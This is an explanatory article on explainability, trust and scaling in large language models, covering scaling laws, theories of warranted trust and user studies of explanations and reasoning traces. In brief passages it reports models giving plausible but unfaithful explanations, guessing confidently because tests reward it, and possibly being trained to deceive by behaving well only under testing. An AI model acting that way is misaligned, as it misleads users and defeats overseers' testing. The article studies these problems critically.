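# Explainability, trust and scaling in large generative models

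## What do explainability, trust and scaling mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, images or other content after training on a large amount of existing data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which generate text. Explainability is how well someone can explain such a model's behaviour in terms that a given person understands. Many researchers and regulators hold that people cannot properly trust a generative model without explainability. Some add that the industry's main way of improving models, making them larger and training them on more data, also makes them harder to explain.

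### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them with a neural network, which is a calculation arranged in layers. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes on a new set of numbers. These weights are the model's parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given piece of input. Some layers also mix information between tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

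The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again to get the next token. A 300-word answer takes several hundred of these runs.

The parameters start out random, and training sets them by reducing a measure called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 2.30 if the model gave "chocolate" a 10% chance and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Many image generators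 are instead trained to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's words.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly because its training data contain few examples of instructions paired with responses, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on human ratings of its answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company's models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, during the reinforcement-learning stage.

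Programmers do not write rules for what the model should say about any topic. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed". The developer can print out every parameter and activation, but no one can tell from these numbers why the chatbot recommended one drug over another. The numbers are unlabelled, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, which the superposition hypothesis is meant to explain. The usual term "black box" is therefore slightly misleading for the developer, who can see inside the model but cannot interpret what is there. Users of a commercial model often can do neither, because the company keeps the parameters private.

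### What counts as an explanation

Researchers disagree on whether explainability and interpretability mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues use the terms interchangeably. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) keep an older distinction in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. In their view, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings directly, as with a small decision tree. Explainability applies when the model is too complex for that and someone needs a second method to explain why it produced an output. By that standard no large language model is interpretable, and the open question is how good the second methods are. When an author does not distinguish the two terms, they can be treated as synonyms.

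A more important difference is between explaining one output and explaining the whole model. A local explanation covers a single case, such as why a chatbot flagged a particular clause in a contract. A global explanation covers how the model works overall, such as how it tells risky clauses from harmless ones. Having one does not give you the other. A lawyer may learn that the words "without notice" triggered the flag and still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next contract. An engineer who understands in general how the model treats contracts may not be able to say why it flagged this clause.

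Explanations can also be wrong even when they look right. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to choose between two job applicants, and it picks Anna, giving her greater experience as the reason. The employer swaps the names on the two CVs, changes nothing else, and asks again in a fresh conversation. The chatbot picks Anna again, although the CV under her name now shows less experience. The name, rather than the experience, must have decided the choice. The chatbot's explanation was plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader. A faithful explanation, which reports what actually caused the output, would have had to mention the name.

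Generative models make this problem worse than it was for older systems because they produce fluent reasons on request. Many also write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text before an answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether the output is faithful to the reasoning users see. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, but a faithful one may be of no use to a lay reader if it consists of ten thousand activations. The definition of explainability includes "a given person" because what explains an output to an engineer with a week to spare may explain nothing to a patient.

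### Trust and reliance

Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as the willingness of end users to adopt an AI system and believe what it produces. A more demanding definition is a person's willingness to depend on a model despite the risk that it will fail. Under this definition, asking a chatbot for the dose of a child's medicine requires far more trust than asking it for a limerick.

Trust is a person's attitude toward a model, and trustworthiness is a property of the model. A model is trustworthy if it does what the person depends on it to do, so the same model can be trustworthy for translating menus but not for calculating doses. People can trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one, and formal accounts of trust are largely attempts to specify when the attitude matches the property. Trust is warranted when it is caused by the model's trustworthiness and would fall if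 that trustworthiness fell.

Two doctors might trust a medical chatbot equally, one because she likes its confident prose and the other because he checks a sample of its answers against the literature every month. If an update makes the chatbot less accurate but leaves its prose as good as before, the first doctor will go on trusting it, while the second will notice the change. Only the second doctor's trust was warranted, even in the months when the chatbot gave them both correct answers.

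Reliance is a behavior, so a person can rely on a model without trusting it at all, as a clerk may when an employer requires the software. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, and overreliance means accepting wrong ones. Researchers can count how often each occurs in an experiment, but warranted trust is much harder to measure.

These distinctions matter for a common argument for explainability. Zhao and colleagues write that it builds "appropriate trust" in end users by showing them the reasoning behind a prediction. Atakishiyev and colleagues say, more cautiously, that suitable explanations might foster trust. But an explanation often only has to be plausible to do that. The employer in the example above may well trust the chatbot more after hearing about Anna's experience. An explanation warrants trust in the model only if it is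 faithful enough that a bad model would produce a visibly worse one.

### Scaling and the loss formula

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, its training data and its computation together. Developers can plan for it because the effect on loss is regular. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results that is still the standard one:

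L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, "I really like" could have continued with "tea". The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, E and the exponents a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data, and the exponents set how fast the two terms shrink. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that a model with too few parameters for its data can learn little from more data, while one with too little data for its parameters leaves the additional parameters undertrained.

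The constants in the original paper were inaccurate because the fitting procedure stopped too early, and rounding in the published text added to the error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points read from one of the paper's graphs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies these values to Gopher and Chinchilla, two models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, and to an imaginary Chinchilla with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

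| Model | N | D | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla, both times ten | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used the same computing budget, but Chinchilla reached a lower loss with a quarter of the parameters because it was trained on far more text. It also did better on a large range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. The model in the last row uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla and lowers the loss by under 5%. Its typical probability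 for the correct next token (the geometric mean) is 15.2%, up from 13.9% for Chinchilla.

Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, the period in which OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Part of the gain in ability came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Kaplan stresses.

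The formula is an empirical fit. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found it accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several percent where model size and data are badly out of balance. Their replacement raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to an additional exponent, which lets size and data interact. It predicts loss more accurately but, like the original, predicts only loss.

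Neither version contains a term for how understandable the model is. Two models with the same loss would get the same score, even though one could be much easier to explain than the other. A developer who uses the formula to choose N and D is therefore choosing for loss alone, and any change in explainability is a side effect. This gives the phrase "scaling without regard to interpretability" a concrete meaning, though it doesn't show that the side effect is bad. When Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use loss to pace their work, he had to add understanding as a separate condition. In Kaplan's summary, companies would commit not to cross a given limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

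### Three claims

The position that explanation is a requirement for trust, and that scaling undermines it, consists of three claims:

1. Warranted trust in a generative model needs an explanation of its outputs.
2. Present methods do not supply such explanations for large models.
3. Scaling without regard to interpretability widens the gap between what models do and what anyone can explain.

A survey by Zhao and colleagues ties users' trust to explanation, and says that larger models are harder to understand because of their internal complexity and vast training data. It adds that scale also helps explanation in some ways, since large models can put their reasoning into words and help to explain other models. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that how a language model predicts the next token is "not generally understandable by humans". Pachocki compares the study of these systems to neuroscience,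 where researchers find small mechanisms but cannot describe how the whole works in a way that people can fully understand. He adds that the results of large training runs get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. This is a well-placed insider's judgement, and he gives no measurement to support it.

Each claim can hold or fail without the others. A hospital might accept that nobody can explain a large model but trust it anyway because of its long record of good test results, and so reject the claim that trust needs explanation. Explanation may also be necessary for trust and out of reach for reasons that have little to do with scaling. If no method can explain even a model with 100 million parameters, keeping models at their present size would not make them explainable. The gap could also widen while explanation methods improve, if the models' abilities grew faster.

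The practical consequences depend on which of these claims are true. If trust needs explanation and the methods for explaining models fall short, there is a case for keeping large models out of some uses for now, whether or not they get larger. A case for changing how companies train their models depends on the claim about scaling also being true. If trust does not need explanation, the limits of the methods are still a problem for engineers looking for faults, but they are no longer a reason for users to withhold trust.

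## Why would a user need an explanation before trusting a model?

People usually want an explanation when they have to act on an answer that they cannot check. For example, a patient who reads in a chatbot's answer that two drugs are safe to take together must decide whether to take them. If she could see how the model reached that answer, she might notice a mistake, such as confusing two drugs with similar names. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. An explanation could help a user decide whether to do either.

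### When a good test score misleads

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that accuracy on a test is not enough for either kind of trust. Their main example is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It labelled posts from internet discussion groups as Christianity or atheism, and got 94% right on posts it had not seen in training. They then applied LIME, their method for explaining single predictions, which removes words from a text at random and works out which removals change the output most. For one post, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

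On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier got 57.3% right, not much better than chance. A second classifier, trained on posts with many of these giveaway words removed, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. The test could not reveal the flaw because the test posts shared it with the training posts, but a person with ordinary knowledge of religion could spot it in the explanation.

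An explanation can also help by lowering trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten of the students said they trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had driven the predictions, only three did.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

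Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people trust a model to keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. They call warranted trust intrinsic if it comes from the model's reasoning and extrinsic if it comes from the model's observed behaviour. A patient might trust one doctor because he cites respected studies for his advice, and another because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

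Intrinsic trust is hard to get because the user has to understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match her own idea of good reasoning. A layperson could understand every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still have no intrinsic trust in it, because she doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that explanation can fail even with perfect communication and no conflict of interest. If so, people will always have to trust some things that nobody can explain to them.

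Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation, which may be an expert's opinion, the model's record in use or its results on a test. It is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases the user will give the model, and if only a model able to satisfy the contract could pass. The newsgroup test met neither condition.

On this account, either an explanation or a good track record can warrant trust in a model. Anyone who argues that users need explanations therefore has to show that a good track record is weak evidence of trustworthiness for generative models in particular.

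### What is different about generative models

A spam filter sorts email into two categories, so a tester can count its mistakes. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that large language models have no such fixed inputs and outputs. People may use the same AI search engine to research a report and to write a poem, and they need different things from it for each task. Even the developer cannot fully anticipate what a model can do with a given input until someone tries it. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and an update can change its answers without notice. A good score on past test questions is therefore limited evidence of how well the model will handle a new request.

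Many outputs also have no single correct answer to compare them with. Two good summaries of a long report may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad summary may contain only true statements but leave out the main finding. To check a summary, someone has to read the report, which is the work the user wanted to avoid.

A language model's errors can be hard to spot because they are fluent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many false statements to training and testing that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model optimised for such tests will guess, and its wrong guesses read as well as its right answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found in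 every round of its study that mistakes get harder to identify as the language resembles understanding more closely.

Errors matter more when the model can act. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false statement can carry over into the model's use of other software or into a financial transaction. Companies seem to want explanations for this reason. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) surveyed 370 executives, and 76.1% rated a record of an AI agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Slightly more, 80.2%, gave the same rating to automatic safeguards, which block an agent when it breaks a rule and can do so without explaining anything.

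### High stakes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make serious decisions often have to combine a model's output with facts that the model did not use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not use the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that factor themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this, and they could not learn it from an accuracy figure. Her paper is about predictive models in courts and hospitals, but this argument applies equally to chatbots. A doctor who gets a treatment suggestion from a chatbot has the same problem if she cannot tell whether it took the patient's kidney disease into account.

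Rudin rejects the usual remedy for a black-box model, which is to add a second model that explains it. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong, so Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. She wants models that people can understand directly, and argues that they need not be less accurate.

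That conclusion is too strong, because imperfect evidence still counts and many useful scientific explanations are not exactly true. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, also hold that an explanation can be valuable without replicating the model's exact reasoning. But Rudin is right that users need some idea of when the explanation fails.

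In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, warns of a different risk, that training could produce models that deceive people. A deceptive model would behave well during testing, so good behaviour would be poor evidence of honesty. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, such a model could pass the evaluation and still break the contract, and extrinsic trust would lose its basis. Amodei wants researchers to be able to examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception, much as a doctor uses an MRI scan. He also argues that developers cannot put firm limits on the errors of a system they do not understand, which keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work.

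This is a strong argument for explainability, but mainly for developers and inspectors. Few patients would look at the scan themselves. They would rely on the experts who had, which Jacovi and colleagues count as extrinsic trust. The possibility of deception is a reason for someone to understand the model, but it doesn't follow that every user needs an explanation of every answer.

### How much an explanation should raise confidence

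Suppose a model gets 80% of a user's questions right, and that 95% of its right answers come with a sound-looking explanation. What the user should conclude from seeing one depends on how often wrong answers come with one too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that the answer is right:

P(right | E) = P(E | right) × P(right) / [P(E | right) × P(right) + P(E | wrong) × P(wrong)]

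Here E means that an answer comes with an explanation that looks sound, and P(E | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that have one. If that share is 90%, the formula gives 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.18), or about 81%. If it is 30%, the formula gives 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.06), or about 93%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong.

| Share of wrong answers with a sound-looking explanation | Right answers with one | Wrong answers with one | Chance the answer is right if one appears | Chance if none appears |
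|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 760 | 180 | 81% | 67% |
| 30% | 760 | 60 | 93% | 22% |

In the 90% case, reading the explanation changes the user's confidence by one percentage point. If right and wrong answers came with convincing explanations equally often, she would learn nothing from them about whether an answer was right. An explanation should raise trust only to the extent that it would have looked different if the answer had been wrong.

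A user who misjudges what share of wrong answers come with a good explanation can end up worse off than with no explanation. Suppose she assumes the share is 30% when it is really 90%. She will accept 940 explained answers expecting about 69 of them to be wrong, but 180 will be wrong.

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a model's output. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the photograph mattered to the model's output, but they don't help a user decide between the two labels. Rudin adds that researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

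Generative models produce fluent reasons on request, so they may well be closer to the 90% case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the structured, persuasive output of reasoning models can make false content more credible. Lipton (2016) had already warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones, whether or not they intend to.

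A faithful explanation does better because it includes the model's mistake. If the model confused two drugs, a faithful explanation will mention the wrong drug, and a pharmacist can catch the error. A patient who knows neither drug may find the same explanation sound, so faithfulness alone does not lower the share of wrong answers that look well explained to her.

To estimate the shares in the table, someone must collect answers, establish which were right and count how many came with a convincing explanation. When answers are hard to test, it is therefore also hard to know how useful the explanations are, unless users can check their content directly. Jacovi and colleagues propose a similar test for trust in a whole model, which is to measure users' trust, secretly make the model worse or better, and then measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

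### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long managed without the explanations that people now demand of AI. *Data over dialogue* (2025) repeats his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified because they had good evidence that the drugs worked. A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and concludes that where accuracy and interpretability conflict, accuracy should come first in medicine, since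 a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

Defenders of explanation reply that a drug trial tests a fixed compound, at set doses, for a named condition, whereas a general chatbot has no fixed use. According to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), this makes trust harder to establish than for older models with one well-defined task, and continual updates add to the difficulty. London's position is compatible with this reply, because he wants regulators to limit AI systems to the specific tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate. Few people use chatbots that way, but a hospital could restrict a generative model to drafting discharge letters, keep the same version in use and test it on the hospital's records. The comparison with drugs would then be much closer, so London's argument would apply to that model too, and the reply would hold only for open-ended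 use.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, think that medical AI should be compared to X-ray machines rather than drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, and they must know something about how it works because it can fail in ways that they need to control. AI can too, for instance when the patients at a new hospital differ from those in the training data. They also think that medicine can both test a model and explain it. The X-ray comparison supports training users and teaching them generally how the model works. It gives less support to explaining each output, because a radiographer does not need a separate explanation of every image.

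*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) concedes London's point about health outcomes, but argues that medicine also involves relations between people, and that an opaque system deprives patients of answers about their own treatment. Holm discusses a system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above a less drastic one. Holm thinks accuracy may be enough for some medical decisions, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

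### What is the explanation for?

The woman in Holm's example wants reasons so that she can take part in a decision, even if she never doubts the system's accuracy. The researchers who examined the newsgroup classifier wanted to find a fault. Lipton complains that people use the word "interpretability" for several aims, often without defining it. Besides trust, he lists finding clues to causes, making sure that a model will work in new conditions, giving people useful information and checking that decisions are fair. He notes that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, then sufficient accuracy would establish it and interpretability would add nothing.

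"The Mythos of Model Interpretability" suggests that people ask for interpretability when test scores fail to capture what they care about. One of its examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. The predictions would have been correct when tested on the hospital's old records, but a doctor who saw what the model had learned about asthma would have objected.

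Lipton asks researchers who offer after-the-fact explanations to state their aim and show that the explanations achieve it. Different aims can require different explanations. Someone contesting a refused loan needs a faithful account of that decision, because a merely plausible one could lead her to dispute the wrong thing. A doctoral student who asks where to submit a paper can use any reasons she can weigh against what she already knows, even if they played no part in producing the advice.

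## Do explanations help people rely on models at the right times?

One aim of explanations is to help users decide when to accept a model's answer, and researchers can test this directly. They give people a model that is sometimes wrong, show explanations to only some participants, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. If explanations help, the gap between the number of right and wrong answers accepted should be wider in the group that sees them.

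### Trust, reliance and accuracy

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to mix up. Stated trust is what people say in a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they follow the model. Accuracy is how often they get the task right with the model's help.

People can say they trust a model less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers to evidence. Its 26 participants said they trusted the model significantly less than with an ordinary interface, but they relied on it about as much.

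Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in people's judgment. On a yes-or-no question, someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both a and w by ten percentage points. If the model is right half the time, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, the person's accuracy rises by eight points, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

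Researchers faced this problem before chatbots were common. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) argued that experimenters can't vary interpretability directly. They can vary things like the number of inputs a model uses or whether people can see its workings, and then measure whether people can predict its output, follow it and catch its errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that explanations had improved accuracy in earlier studies only when the AI alone was more accurate than people, whether or not they had its help. Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often then tends to improve their accuracy.

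Bansal and colleagues paired participants with an AI of similar accuracy on three sets of tasks. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, which might help people more than the charts and highlighted words of older systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called "Theta". The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT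 and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of them were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

The first two columns of figures below are the study's results. The others come from applying the formula above to those results. The last column also assumes that people would accept answers from a better model at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
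|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw no explanation or sources accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both. When explanations came without sources, participants rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the explanations gave them almost no help in telling the two apart. This is close to the extreme case in the Bayes example, where right and wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28% when the answer was wrong.

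The last column shows why a company might add explanations anyway. On these figures, adding an explanation to an answer with sources raises average accuracy once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, but users still accept about three quarters of the model's mistakes.

Explanations also fail to convey how likely the model's answer is to be right, which researchers can estimate roughly from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three models to exam and trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with an explanation, but not the model's probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

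Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates by how often a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people reading the standard explanations scored only 59% to 60%.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of the model's confidence.

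Persuasive explanations do not seem to help either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

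Neutral explanations made people follow the model significantly more often than the prediction alone did, but no style of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. The model was right most of the time, so more agreement should have raised accuracy. An analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance suggests that it didn't because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

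At least one study is a clear exception. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Participants got 48.5% right when they saw only the model's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation, which is better than the model did alone. They corrected 27.5% of the model's errors without explanations, and more than that but fewer than half with them. To reach 72.5% accuracy, they must also have accepted more than 87% of the model's right answers, up from 62.5% without explanations.

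So the explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, which merely persuasive text could not have done. This is probably because an LSAT logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against the question. To check a claim about Brazil's population, the reader would need an outside source.

### Showing users the model's reasoning

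Many chatbots now show users a chain of thought or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. They split 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

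| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation improves people's judgment. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference, such as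 the drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations, could easily be due to chance. The paper's main text has no significance tests.

More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning text helpful. When they called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. They accepted 36% of the answers when they called the text unhelpful, and 67% of those judgments were correct. A person's sense of having understood the model's reasoning seems to be a poor sign that the answer is right.

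People notice some flaws in reasoning, but often accept the answer anyway. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 68 people answers to factual questions, along with either sound or flawed reasoning. In one example, the chatbot correctly said that Miami is not on the West Coast, but said in its reasoning that the city is in California. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

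Sun and colleagues also varied the final sentence, which expressed either confidence or doubt about the model's reasoning. Acceptance was 96% with the confident sentence and 84% with the doubtful one. This difference was larger than the one between sound and flawed reasoning, even though such a sentence gives readers nothing to check.

The format of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors in it, and people do not always prefer the format that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them in six formats. In the favourite format, with 26% of the votes, the model states a plan and then carries it out. Participants located 57% of the errors in this format and saw errors in 19% of the texts that had none. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which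 got 22% of the votes, they located 95.5% of the errors and saw errors in 7.7% of the texts that had none.

The gap in error-finding is large, but each person checked only one text in each format, so these rates come from a few dozen judgments. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas chatbot users usually aren't looking for them.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a similar split between impressions and results. Readers found a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems more useful and easier to use when it was rewritten to suit them, but they were not significantly better at judging or correcting the answers, and their trust did not change significantly. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people find summaries easier to understand than DeepSeek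 R1's full reasoning. This is a good reason to offer summaries, although the summary helped people less than the full text in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from doing so, which makes overreliance partly a choice. This theory fits many of the results above. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. People overrelied more when the explanations were harder to understand, and less when they were paid a bonus for doing the task properly.

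On this view, an explanation helps when reading it is an easy way to check the answer. The LSAT explanations probably made checking easy. Theta's explanations were easy to read, but readers could not tell from them whether the stated facts were true.

Links to sources make such facts easier to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67% to 73%. People also spent longer on a question with a wrong answer when it came with sources, 1.39 minutes compared with 0.89 minutes when it had neither sources nor an explanation.

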